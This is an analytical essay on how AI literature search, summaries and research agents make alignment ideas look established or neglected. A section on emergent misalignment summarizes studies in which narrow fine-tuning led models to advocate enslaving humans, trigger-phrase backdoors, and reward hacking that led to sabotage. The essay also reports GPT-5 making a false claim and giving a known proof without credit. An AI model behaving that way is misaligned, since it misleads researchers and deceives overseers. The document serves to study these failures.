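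The second main result, which is closer to the question of who reads whom, is that papers following up the same piece of AI research cite each other 22% less than papers following up the same piece of other research. Hao and colleagues measured this by taking every pair of papers that cite the same original work and calculating the share of pairs in which one paper cites the other. If n papers cite the original, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so ten papers make 45. A 22% drop would mean that seven of those pairs (15.6%) have a citation between them instead of nine (20%).

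Hao and colleagues interpret this as scientists gathering around popular papers without engaging with one another. But papers that cited AI work also covered a slightly wider range of topics, by 3.46%, so they would have had less reason to cite each other. For example, a new image-analysis method might attract users in both cancer research and geology. Hao and colleagues also found that the most similar pairs of papers with no citation between them were much closer in topic than the most similar pairs with one, which suggests that some researchers were duplicating work they didn't know about. However, there were about ten times as many pairs without a citation, so the closest of them would probably be closer even by chance.

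### Research agents stay near their starting papers

AI agents that propose research projects show more directly what happens between reading and choosing a question. In *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, Tang and Yang (2026) used five agent designs and five language models to generate 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas. Each agent started from five related papers, and all but the simplest design could search for more. The agents were prompted for novel ideas, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before".

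Tang and Yang measured how far each idea was from the average of its five starting papers, using cosine distance (one minus cosine similarity). The mean distance was 0.322 for the agents' ideas and 0.410 for later human papers that cited at least one of the starting papers. Some of this gap probably arises because the agents were told to build on all five papers, while a human paper may cite one of them in passing and be about something else.

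Search seemed to help agents move away from the starting papers. The design without search averaged a distance of only 0.265 from them, while Agent Laboratory, a design in which several agents discuss a proposal, reached 0.382. But Agent Laboratory's ideas were also more alike than any other design's. On average, two of its ideas in the same area were 0.541 apart, compared with 0.554 for all the agents and 0.599 for human papers. The ideas as a group covered a narrower range even though each had moved further from its starting point, much like the ten researchers with their longer lists.

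Most differences from earlier work were in the methods. About 90% of the ideas included a method that wasn't in the starting papers, but only 10.5% included a new research question. Four of the five language models were fairly small, but this doesn't seem to make the results out of date, because the larger GPT-5.4 produced ideas that were even closer to the starting papers (0.289) and to each other (0.518).

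Two case studies with stronger agents suggest that a good literature review doesn't prevent this. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers, along with six days and $3,000 for the model's own use. One question, which came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and was close to alignment, was whether a language model's personality traits can be separated, measured and controlled by changing the model's weights. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the results.

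Both authors were impressed by the agents' literature reviews and thought the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, but they firmly rejected both finished papers. The agent working on personality traits had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after about five, having tried only one of its three planned approaches. The second agent, which was trying to detect when a model's predictions become unreliable on new data, abandoned six approaches within 14 hours and then never looked for another, although it had 110 hours left.

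The finished papers also cited far fewer works than the originals, 16 against 52 in one case and 36 against 69 in the other. Kirgis and colleagues describe the agents' engagement with earlier work as shallow. The reviewers had already answered the questions in their own way and knew that an AI had written the papers, so they may have been harsher than usual. Two questions are far too few for a general estimate, but a run of the second question with another company's model had many of the same problems. The case studies at least show that an agent can find a wide range of work and then make little use of it.

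### Giving agents different topics

Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, came closest to measuring how widely agents cite as a group. They had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals in four areas of computer science, using only papers published up to 2025, and compared the proposals with papers that people published in 2026. To score citation diversity, they first divided the number of distinct works cited by the total number of citations, the ratio that falls from 0.33 to 0.10 in the example of the ten researchers. They then lowered the score if proposals cited fewer works than a typical human paper.

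When agents knew only the general area and chose their own topics, their citations were usually less diverse than those in the human papers. Assigning each agent a topic made the citations much more diverse. In the area of machine learning systems, the human papers scored 13.5% for citation diversity. Agents using K2 Horizon, one of the models, scored 9.3% when they chose their own topics and 35.7% with assigned topics. Showing them a list of the area's most common topics, with the share of papers on each, raised the score only to 10.3%.

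The comparison with people may make the agents' reading look wider than it was. The ratio tends to fall as a collection grows, because later papers cite many works that earlier ones already cited. Each group of agents wrote 300 proposals, while the human collections ranged from 1,136 to 5,188 papers. The low scores of the agents that chose freely are therefore more convincing, but a score of 35.7% doesn't show that agents read more widely than a human community. The comparison between K2 Horizon's own scores doesn't have this problem, since those groups were the same size.

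Research groups that run many agents on one subject could therefore get more varied reading by dividing the subject among them than by asking each one to be original. But even with assigned topics, no group of agents produced ideas as varied as those in the human papers. The agents' citations also still matched what people later cited poorly, at about a quarter of the level Zhong and colleagues found when they compared human papers with one another. An agent can raise its diversity score by citing obscure papers that have little to do with its proposal, so varied references are useful only if somebody checks that they are relevant.

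## How an alignment idea comes to look established

An AI-written summary can cite twenty papers for an idea even if nobody has repeated the original experiment. To be established, an idea needs successful tests by other groups and on other models, and good answers to its critics. Checking for these means reading the papers closely. Counting the papers and their citations and copying their confident wording is much easier, so summaries tend to rely on those cues.

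Independence is also a matter of degree. Two laboratories may publish separate papers that use the same model, the same training data and the same AI system to grade the answers, and a fault in any of these would affect both. Statisticians have a formula for the simplest case, in which n equally reliable sources estimate the same quantity and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ. Together they are worth

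n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent sources. Twenty sources with unrelated errors are worth 20. If the correlation is 0.5 they are worth 1.9, and if they all repeat one experiment they are worth one.

### Twenty introductions, one experiment

Suppose a team reports that a training method makes a model less deceptive. Twenty later papers repeat this claim in their introductions, with a citation, but none tests it. An AI tool that searches for evidence on the method may find all twenty, and could truthfully report that many papers describe the method as effective. If review articles cite the introductions and newer papers cite the reviews, a reader of the newer papers has to follow three citations to reach the only data.

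Greenberg (2009), in *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, traced a real case of this in medicine. Many researchers believed that in inclusion body myositis, a muscle disease, muscle fibres produce and are damaged by β amyloid, the protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's disease. Greenberg collected the 242 English-language papers in PubMed that addressed this belief and the 675 citations they gave for their statements about it.

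Four papers with supporting data, all from one laboratory, received 94% of the 214 citations to experimental evidence. The other 6% went to six papers whose data weakened or contradicted the belief. Two of those six came from the same laboratory as the four, so trust in that laboratory doesn't fully explain the pattern. Researchers neglected its inconvenient results, and in at least one case the laboratory did too.

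Greenberg also counted citation paths, which are chains of citations leading from one paper to another. Between 1996 and 2007, supportive citations grew sevenfold to 636, while supportive paths grew 777-fold to 220,553. Reviews make paths multiply quickly. If ten papers cite a review that cites four experiments, those 14 citations create 40 paths from the papers to the experiments. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95% of the paths, so anyone who relied on reviews would mostly have seen that group's selection of the evidence.

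Some claims became firmer just by passing from paper to paper. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it when stating as fact that the deposits come before other damage. Nine of the 37 citations for this claim were to papers that didn't discuss timing.

Greenberg didn't test whether the belief was true, and he studied only one belief, which may be an unusually bad case. But the pattern also appears elsewhere. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer* describes 51 studies of surgery to remove cancer that has spread to the lungs. The studies cited one another heavily, while an article questioning the surgery received two citations. In research on the chemical bisphenol A, *Selective citation in scientific literature* found that researchers were 1.5 times as likely to cite a paper if it reported harm to health.

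### Do researchers cite results that hold up?

Citation counts can mislead because researchers often cite unreliable work. In *Nonreplicable publications are cited more than replicable ones*, Serra-Garcia and Gneezy (2021) used the results of three large replication projects to compare citations to 80 papers from leading psychology, economics and general science journals. By the end of 2019, the papers that failed to replicate had on average 153 more citations than those that replicated. The gap stayed much the same after the projects published their results, and only 12% of later citations to the failed papers mentioned the failure.

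Experts who bet on the outcomes predicted fairly well which papers would replicate, so asking a specialist about a result may be more useful than looking up its citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy suggest, but don't claim to have shown, that journals accept weaker evidence for more interesting results and that these results attract citations.

All 80 papers in their sample appeared in prominent journals, so the comparison can't settle whether a paper with 500 citations is more reliable than one with none. *Low replicability can support robust and efficient science* reaches the milder conclusion that citations don't predict replicability in psychology, which is probably safer to rely on.

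Citations respond to failed replications, but slowly. *Failing to replicate predicts citation declines in psychology* (Clark, Connor and Isch, 2023) studied 228 papers that had failed to replicate and estimated that the published failure was associated with an average citation decline of 14%. A paper on course for another 500 citations would still get about 430. Many famous results have also never been suitably tested. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found eligible replications for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies. Since language models tend to favour highly cited papers, their summaries may give a good deal of space to results that nobody has checked.

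People also distorted the finding about citations, evidently without any help from AI. *Non-replicable work is gaining more citations* (2021), an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reported that researchers had cited the failed papers over 150 times more often, when the difference was about 150 citations per paper. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had contributed to the mistake by writing that papers that replicate are "cited 153 times less".

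### How summaries drop the conditions

In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) tested whether language models' summaries state broader conclusions than the original texts. They collected 4,900 summaries by ten models, covering 200 abstracts and 100 full medical articles. They counted a conclusion as broad if it described a whole category without quantities, put the result in the present tense or recommended an action. For example, one abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. Llama 3.3 70B's summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for such patients and omitted the doses and the 26-week period.

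These are the results for the 100 medical abstracts, of which 20 had a broad conclusion to begin with:

| Model | Broad conclusions, plain request | Broad conclusions, told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |

Telling a model to be accurate usually made its summaries worse. The Claude models did best. Their summaries didn't differ significantly from the abstracts, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet still produced 40 broad conclusions, twice as many as the abstracts had.

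Peters and Chin-Yee also compared models with the experts who summarize medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly broader than the articles, while the odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds can make such differences look larger than they are. The paper reports odds 39 times as high for Llama 3.3's summaries as for the abstracts, but the number of broad conclusions rose from 20 to 89, or about four and a half times. Some of the increase comes from changes of tense, which seem less serious than leaving out a dose.

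All ten of those models are now old, and the closest test on 2026 models measures certainty instead of scope. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, had models rewrite scientific findings as news and used GPT-5.4-mini to judge whether the original or the rewrite sounded more certain. Gemini 3.5 Flash raised the certainty in 50% of cases and lowered it in 20%. Claude Opus 4.7 raised it in 32% and lowered it in 24%, while GPT-5.4 raised it in 15% and lowered it in 31%. So not all newer models tend to exaggerate, but all three changed the certainty in roughly half of cases or more.

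News style may account for some of this. The test on whole abstracts is closer to a literature review, but it covered only five smaller models. These models changed the certainty of 15% to 25% of the claims, and raised it 3.1 to 11.3 times as often as they lowered it. Those figures are provisional because Belem and colleagues had checked their AI judge against people on single sentences but not on whole documents. In a separate test on sentences, models told to preserve certainty raised it about as often as they lowered it, but still changed it in about 40% of the rewrites.

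*No significant differences between large language model prompting strategies and human experts* reports a more reassuring result for GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.0, which summarized a medical consensus on knee rehabilitation. But a consensus statement already consists of general recommendations, so a summary of it has fewer experimental conditions to leave out.

The source text can be overconfident too. Thelwall (2026), in *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?*, had a language model rate how strongly articles in eight journals stated their main result. In six of them, the claim was weakest in the discussion section, which a tool limited to abstracts does not process. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that cautious words such as "may" and "suggest" became 22.8% less common in machine learning abstracts after language models came into use.

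Scientists may leave out qualifications because they expect their colleagues to supply them. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate conclusions such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Laypeople rated unqualified statements like this as more general and more credible than most scientists did, and both models rated them higher still.

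A model may favour the expected conclusion even when it is given the conflicting results. *When Scientific Contradictions Are Lost in Translation* (Zeevi, Jensen and Strome, 2026) tested this with 48 artificial sets of laboratory reports. In each set, one explanation satisfied 23 of 24 constraints, and another satisfied only 22 but fitted textbook biology better. Claude Opus 5 chose the better-supported explanation in 27% of cases, and in 79% when the reports were changed so that biology no longer favoured either explanation. GPT-5.6 Sol went from 65% to 77%, a difference that could be due to chance. A scientist might reasonably trust established biology over one extra constraint, as Zeevi and colleagues more or less acknowledge. But if a model reads the literature this way, an idea will tend to keep looking established after contrary results appear.

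### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is the finding that training a model on a narrow bad task can make it misbehave in unrelated ways. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for code and the assistant supplied code with undisclosed security flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would wish for. Its answers included dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans.

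This happened in about 20% of answers to eight selected questions, and in about 6% on a wider set the researchers had fixed in advance. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to the eight questions. The effect was much weaker in some other models. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model from Alibaba, gave such answers about 5% of the time, and GPT-4o mini almost never did.

In a control experiment, users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The assistant still wrote insecure code, but the broad misbehaviour practically disappeared, so what the examples imply about the assistant's intentions seems to matter. In another version, the model learned to write insecure code only when the request contained a trigger phrase, and it then misbehaved only when the phrase was present.

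Other groups soon varied the training. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. They found the effect in three families of models, some of them very small, at rates of up to 40%. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI produced the effect with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its outputs instead of giving it examples to copy. They largely undid it by training on a few hundred harmless examples.

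MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, used a setup closer to ordinary training in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. Their model learned to cheat on real coding tasks and then attempted sabotage in other settings. But they had first given it information about how to cheat, and the wider misbehaviour went away when the training instructions presented cheating as acceptable.

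A summary is probably most likely to leave out the weakest replication. In *The Devil in the Details*, Dickson (2025) trained nine newer open models on insecure code. After the training, they misbehaved in 0.68% of answers, up from 0.07% but still about a thirtieth of GPT-4o's rate.

The abstract by Betley and colleagues contains the sentence "Training on the narrow task of writing insecure code induces broad misalignment." It also contains several qualifications, but a summary with room for one sentence could easily become "Training a language model on a narrow harmful task makes it broadly misaligned." This is what that version loses:

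| Condition | What the experiments found | What the sentence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency | From under 1% of answers to 40%, depending on the model and data | Most of the time |
| Models | Strong in GPT-4o, almost absent in GPT-4o mini | Any model |
| Training data | Little effect if the user had a good reason to ask for insecure code | Any harmful task |
| Circumstances | Sometimes only when a trigger phrase appeared | Everywhere |
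| Permanence | A few hundred harmless examples largely reversed it | Lasting |

By the standards of alignment research, it is well established that narrow training can make models broadly misaligned. Several groups have found this in models from different companies, with different data and training methods. Their work wasn't completely independent, since Turner and colleagues reused the eight questions and also had GPT-4o grade the answers, but a shared fault in the grading is unlikely to explain everything the other teams saw. However, narrow training doesn't have this effect as a general rule.

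An exaggerated account of a real effect can lead people to reject it. Suppose a student reads the one-sentence version, trains a small open model on insecure code and collects 100 answers. If the true rate is 0.68%, the student has about an even chance of seeing no misbehaviour (0.9932¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.51). At GPT-4o's rate of 20%, that result would be practically impossible, so the student might conclude that the original finding was wrong.

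### How often alignment papers report outside checks

Probably few alignment results have been repeated this often. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a July 2026 pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

With only ten papers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0% to 27.8%, so the result is consistent with more than a quarter of alignment papers citing such a check. Navaie also coded every paper alone, and another reader might have disagreed. Navaie treats the figures as indicative until a larger study with two coders is finished.

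The measure also misses later replications, because a paper can't normally cite work that comes after it, and a larger sample won't fix this. The first version of *Emergent Misalignment* would presumably have scored zero, despite all the work that followed. To find out whether a result has held up, a reader has to search later papers for tests of it.

Nine of the ten papers had a substantial discussion of limitations or remaining risks. Alignment researchers seem to state the conditions on their results fairly often, so a careful summary could usually include them.

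### When the number of papers is good evidence

Nobody can trace every claim back to its data, and a newcomer may have no better evidence than the number of papers and citations. Those counts can be reasonable evidence, because if twenty groups had built on a false result, some of them would probably have noticed.

How much this is worth depends on what the twenty groups did. Suppose a reader starts out thinking a result is as likely to be true as false. If it is false, each group that uses it has a 10% chance of noticing and saying so in print. The chance that all twenty stay silent is then 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, and hearing no complaints should raise the reader's confidence from 50% to 89%. If the groups only mention the result in their introductions, the chance of noticing might be 1% each. They would then all stay silent 82% of the time, and the reader's confidence should rise only to 55%.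 (This assumes that the groups notice problems independently and that nobody reports a failure of a true result.)

The number of papers on a result is good evidence for it when later work depends on the result and would visibly fail if it were false. A widely used training technique may well meet that standard, since people who try it find out fairly quickly whether their models improve. A claim about how systems much more capable than today's will behave usually doesn't, because nobody can test it directly yet.

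Silence is also weaker evidence when researchers don't publish their failures. If only one in five groups that notice a problem writes it up, the 10% chance in the example falls to 2%, and silence from all twenty groups raises the reader's confidence to just 60%.

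## How an alignment idea comes to look neglected

A researcher with an idea for making models more honest may ask an AI tool whether anyone has tried it. If the tool finds nothing, the researcher may spend six months repeating an experiment from 2023, or tell a funder that the idea deserves money because nobody is working on it. A search can find little or nothing in four quite different situations:

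| Situation | Example | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| No work exists | Nobody has thought of the idea | Only a wide search that still finds nothing |
| The work is outside the index | A forum post, when the tool covers only journals | A search somewhere else |
| The work uses other words | A paper on "steerability", when the query was "alignment" | A search for the other term |
| Somebody tried the idea and never published | A failed experiment that a team dropped after a month | Asking people who might have tried it |

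When a literature search turns up nothing on an alignment idea, the gap is real only if nobody has worked on the idea. Sometimes the work exists but was published somewhere the search didn't cover, which is common in alignment because so much of the work appears on forums and laboratory websites. In other cases, researchers tried the idea, failed and never wrote it up. These cases are the hardest to detect because there is no paper to find. They may also waste the most effort, because several groups can repeat the same failure without knowing that others have tried.

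### What an empty search is worth

Let p be the chance, before searching, that no work exists on an idea, and let r be the search's recall. If no work exists, the search is bound to find nothing, and this happens with probability p. If one relevant work exists, the search misses it with probability 1 − r, so the chance that the work exists and the search misses it is (1 − p)(1 − r). Those are the only two ways to get an empty result, so

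P(no work, given nothing found) = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − r)).

Suppose p is 0.2, because in a busy field somebody has usually had the same idea already.

| Recall | Chance that no work exists, after an empty search |
|---|---|
| 0.95 | 83% |
| 0.6 | 38% |
| 0.1 | 22% |

If a search with a recall of 0.1 finds nothing, the chance that no prior work exists barely rises from its initial 20%. Even with a recall of 0.6, which would be hard for many tools to reach, prior work is still more likely than not to exist. A researcher can roughly estimate recall by checking whether the search finds papers already known to be relevant.

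The formula assumes that there is at most one work to find. If there were five, and the search had an independent 60% chance of finding each, it would miss all five only about 1% of the time, and an empty result would mean a 96% chance of a real gap. But misses usually have a common cause. If all five works are forum posts, or all use a term the researcher hasn't heard of, the search will tend to miss them together, and the chance of a real gap falls back towards 38%. Likewise, two searches that each have a recall of 0.6 and whose misses are independent would raise the chance from 38% to 61%, but running the same query twice in the same tool adds very little.

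The formula also works for unpublished attempts, if p is the chance that nobody has tried the idea and r is the share of all attempts that the search finds. Suppose half of attempts are never published. A search that finds 95% of published work then finds only 47.5% of attempts, and an empty result leaves a 32% chance that nobody has tried the idea. Finding all published work would raise this only to 33%, so past a certain point emailing people makes more sense than searching further.

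### Three maps of the field

Newcomers often start from a list or database that someone else compiled. In 2026 a newcomer to AI safety built such a database with the help of Claude, Anthropic's model. Claude listed as many AI safety papers as it could find, and these plus the papers on existing reading lists came to about 350. The next step was to collect every paper that cited at least three of these, about 8,000 in all. Claude then read the roughly 3,000 it confidently classified as AI safety and wrote a summary and topic tags for each. The database has close to 4,000 papers.

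The database's creator warns that blog posts and other work without an arXiv version are underrepresented, and that the choice of starting papers biases which others are included. That bias could be severe for a small topic. Suppose a paper cites ten earlier works on its subject, more or less at random. If the starting list includes 30% of the works on that subject, the paper has a 62% chance of citing at least three works on the list. If the list includes only 5%, the chance is about 1%. A topic with few papers on the starting list could therefore look almost empty in the finished database, unless its papers also cite well-known works from elsewhere in the field.

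Citations can be missed in interpretability research, which studies what models compute internally. Anthropic's interpretability team publishes on its own website, and most of its papers also have arXiv copies. The database included most of these but missed two, and it had nothing from Distill, an online machine-learning journal. A former member of the team had overlooked the arXiv copies because they had almost no citations, presumably because people cite the web versions. A low citation count wouldn't exclude a paper from the database, which selected papers by what they cited. But if nearly all the citations to one of the 350 starting papers are attached to a web page, the papers that build on it may not be recorded as citing it.

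Arb Research's annual "shallow review" of technical AI safety covers the forums much better. For the 2025 edition, Arb collected every Alignment Forum post, LessWrong posts about AI, the papers of about 120 researchers, and arXiv papers that mentioned "AI alignment", "AI safety" or "steerability". The review included about 800 links, and Arb spent only about two hours on each entry.

A language model did a first pass over the links, but this had "systematic omissions", so people went through the links again by hand. Arb also tried to include early ideas that are hard to pin down, but admits that it mostly captured "legible work on legible problems", meaning work that someone could already write a paper about. This makes it less useful for finding neglected ideas, because an idea that nobody has managed to state clearly is quite likely to be neglected. Arb cautions that leaving out a paper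 or a researcher isn't strong evidence against their relevance.

Unlike an ordinary search, the review estimates how many people work full time on most research agendas, from over 500 on the routine training of current models to between one and ten on how stories about AI in the training data affect a model's behaviour. Even a rough headcount is more relevant than a number of papers, because neglect is about how much effort an idea gets. The review also lists organizations that are active but published nothing that year, and a "graveyard" of abandoned work. For most of these, Arb asked people involved whether it had missed anything, which is about the only way to find the fourth situation.

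One of its entries, "The 'Neglected Approaches' Approach", was for AE Studio, a company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas and builds quick tests of them. The entry listed three outputs and a critique. Someone from the company commented that the links to the outputs were correct but the titles didn't belong to any real paper or post. The critique, titled "The 'Alignment Bonus' is a Dangerous Mirage", didn't seem to exist, and its link was an obvious placeholder.

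The commenter suspected that a language model had made them up. When another reader asked how much AI had helped with the review, Arb replied that its team had written it entirely themselves and pointed to its notes on language model use. According to the notes, the models did one simple task at a time, including extracting details of papers and final formatting, and the team closely watched the results. Either task could have introduced the invented titles even if the team wrote all the prose, but this is a guess. The team did not catch them. A later version of the entry on the review's website, *The "Neglected Approaches" Approach*, lists three real papers, including *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap*, and no critique.

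Invented titles can make real work harder to find. Anyone who searched for the three titles instead of following the links would have found nothing, and might have concluded that AE Studio had produced very little. The commenter didn't know whether other entries had the same problem, and one bad entry among about 80 is weak evidence about the rest.

The third map is a systematic review, the kind of source readers tend to trust most. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) searched Web of Science and Scopus for papers that combined terms for AI with words beginning "safe", "robust" or "align". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential works, which gave them 2,783 candidates, and kept 383. They wanted to show that AI safety includes a lot of practical work on current systems, and the review supports that well.

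The review would be a poor guide to what alignment researchers have neglected. Of its eight types of risk, "noise and outliers" came up most often and "undesirable behavior" least. The examples of undesirable behavior are about whether an agent would let people correct it and what happens when it can change its own code. Alignment researchers have argued about both for years, often on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, which the review didn't cover. It also left out most preprints, apart from those found by following citations. The search query included "robust", which probably brought in many papers on noisy data.

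The search ended on 1 November 2023, so a review dated 2025 includes nothing from 2024. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh state this in their limitations section, but a short AI summary could easily include the ranking of risks and omit the limitations.

### The same problem under another name

Research on the harms of AI has two main communities. AI safety researchers mostly study whether people can control highly capable systems, while AI ethics researchers study harms such as discrimination and unaccountable decisions. The two communities share some problems but use different words for them. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) point out that "interpretability" in safety and "transparency" in ethics both deal with systems that people can't see into. "Scalable oversight" and "accountability" both concern how people can reliably supervise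 complex systems.

Roytburg and Miller collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025, sorted them with 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, and then checked the results with a language model. Of the 6,442 papers that remained, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords and 609 (9.5%) matched both. Someone who searched with all the safety keywords would find 54% of the papers, and someone who used all the ethics keywords would find 55%. Most of the papers they missed would be on other subjects, so these percentages aren't the recall for any particular question. But for a subject that both communities study, such as human oversight, a search in one vocabulary could miss much of the work.

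The researchers are somewhat less separate than their papers. Roytburg and Miller report that 83.1% of collaborations stay within one community, but that about half of the authors with at least two papers had matched keywords from both. Asking one of those authors might be a quick way to learn the other community's terms.

The effect is much larger for research on race. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences. Of the 254 that focused on race, only three described racial harm in the vocabulary of safety. A search that relied on safety terms would find about 1% of these papers, so an empty result would be almost no evidence that the work doesn't exist. It would help a good deal to search the three ethics conferences that published 55% of the papers on race, which accounted for only 2.5% of all the papers classified.

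Silva also found that just eight of 2,182 safety papers mentioned race. That count is low partly because the definitions given to the language models put discrimination under ethics and allowed each paper only one main class. The figure of three papers is less affected, because it depends on the words the papers use. Silva argues that safety research neglects racial harm, which can be true even though 254 papers exist. A researcher should conclude that many people have measured such harm, but that safety evaluations may well not test for it.

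### Solved problems on a list of open ones

Searching by meaning should help with differences in vocabulary, and the best evidence that it does comes from mathematics. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that lists the hundreds of problems Paul Erdős posed and marks each as open or solved. According to Scientific American, Mehtaab Sawhney tried ChatGPT on one of the open problems and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who was on leave from his university to work at OpenAI, then found published solutions to nine more.

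In the first announcement, on 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI accurately wrote that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" Problem 339 by finding that someone had solved it 20 years earlier, as eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype* recounts. Sellke then reported ten problems "listed as open", with partial progress on eleven others. But Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, described these as solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems, a claim The Decoder says other OpenAI researchers repeated. Bloom called Weil's post, since deleted, "a dramatic misrepresentation". Slashdot's *OpenAI's 'Embarrassing' Math* (2025) quotes his explanation that "open" on his site meant only that he personally didn't know of a paper with a solution.

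Some of the criticism went too far the other way. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and presented them as its own. In fact it had given references, and finding them took more than matching words, as the examples in *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025) show:

- Erdős had posed Problem 339 in a 100-page paper with many other problems and about 700 citations, so following the citations by hand would have taken a very long time. GPT-5 Pro found the solution on the first try from a screenshot of the problem's web page.
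- The solution to Problem 515, about the growth of certain complex functions, was a special case of a more general theorem. The paper with the theorem mentions neither Erdős nor the problem, and it uses different terms.
- Problem 1043 had a solution in a brief remark between two theorems in a 1961 paper, which even a published review of that paper had overlooked. Most of the argument was in an earlier paper in German.

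In another case GPT-5 supplied a missing step, which was easy but which a keyword search couldn't have provided. Problem 750 asks about networks in which any m points include nearly m/2 with no links between them. A 1982 paper had proved that in certain networks, for a small number ε, at least (1 − ε)m of any m points can be divided into two sets with no links inside either. GPT-5 observed that the larger set must then have at least (1 − ε)m/2 points, which is enough.

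These were false gaps that had lasted for decades, on a list kept by an expert and read by other mathematicians. Scientific American counted about 100 problems that AI tools had helped move to the solved column since October 2025, mostly through literature search. When a question is precisely stated, AI search can reveal work that specialists have missed, so it would be wrong to think of it mainly as hiding earlier work.

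It is harder to say how much a failed search means. Bloom, Terence Tao and others began posting on the website when language models couldn't find a solution to a problem. *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* describes such a post as a "soft certificate" that no solution is likely to be in print. A tally in *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives reason for some caution. AI systems had solved 57 Erdős problems without significant human involvement and without anyone finding comparable earlier work. For 24 AI solutions, people found comparable earlier work only afterwards. If the two groups don't overlap, about 30% of these apparently new solutions had some precedent, and the share can rise as people find more earlier work.

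That isn't a direct measure of recall, because the tally doesn't separate out the problems that had an earlier failed search. It may also overstate the risk for a typical problem, since the problems AI systems solve alone are presumably easier and more likely to have an earlier solution. The same source describes a separate project that screened 700 conjectures marked as open and addressed 13. Eight of those already had published solutions, and the solutions to the other five seemed to be new.

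A problem can also be open for decades because few people have tried it. In *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Bloom says that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure and had been forgotten until his website made them popular, and that the solutions were often simple variations on known methods. He makes several exceptions, including Problem 90, the unit distance conjecture. The forgotten problems were neglected, but they were labelled "open" just like problems that many people had tried and failed to solve.

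An alignment researcher can't expect results quite this good. An Erdős problem has an exact statement that can serve as the query, and a correct proof from 1961 settles it as well as a new one would. An alignment idea such as "train models to admit their mistakes" covers dozens of different experiments, and a test on a 2023 model doesn't establish what would happen with a current one. A researcher could still make the search more like the mathematicians' by describing the proposed experiment in detail, including the training method and the expected result, and asking for anything equivalent under another name.

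It also matters whether the researcher asks for literature at all. In the same OpenAI paper, the computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan describe asking GPT-5 to solve a problem about error-correcting codes. After several faulty arguments, including a false claim that one of them had already asked the question online and received an answer, GPT-5 produced an elegant proof of half of the result. They worked out the other half themselves and were excited to have an exact solution, but later learned that Noga Alon had posted the same result nearly three years earlier, with exactly the proof GPT-5 had given them.

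When they later asked GPT-5 Pro whether it knew anything about the question, it named Alon's paper. That was a different version of the model, so the new wording may not be the only reason it did so. But a system asked to solve a problem may repeat a known answer without naming its source, and the researcher can easily mistake that answer for a discovery.

### When a new idea looks old

A search can also lead someone to drop a new idea because an existing abstract sounds similar. Many systems that generate research ideas now include an automatic novelty check, and researchers can ask a chatbot to do the same. The checker in *Literature-Grounded Novelty Assessment of Scientific Ideas* (2025) collects the papers most relevant to an idea. A language model then compares the idea with each of them, using examples that experts have marked as novel or not.

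Some checks rely heavily on how similar the texts are. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated research ideas, calculates novelty as

novelty = 0.7 × (score from similarity) + 0.3 × (language model's estimate),

where the first score falls as the idea gets more similar to the papers retrieved. Suppose both scores run from 0 to 1. A new experiment described in familiar terms might get 0.2 for similarity and 0.9 from the model, for a total of 0.41. An old experiment in unusual terms might get 0.9 and 0.3, for a total of 0.72. The old one would come out well ahead. Alignment abstracts on, say, detecting deception can resemble each other closely while describing quite different tests, so this could happen fairly often.

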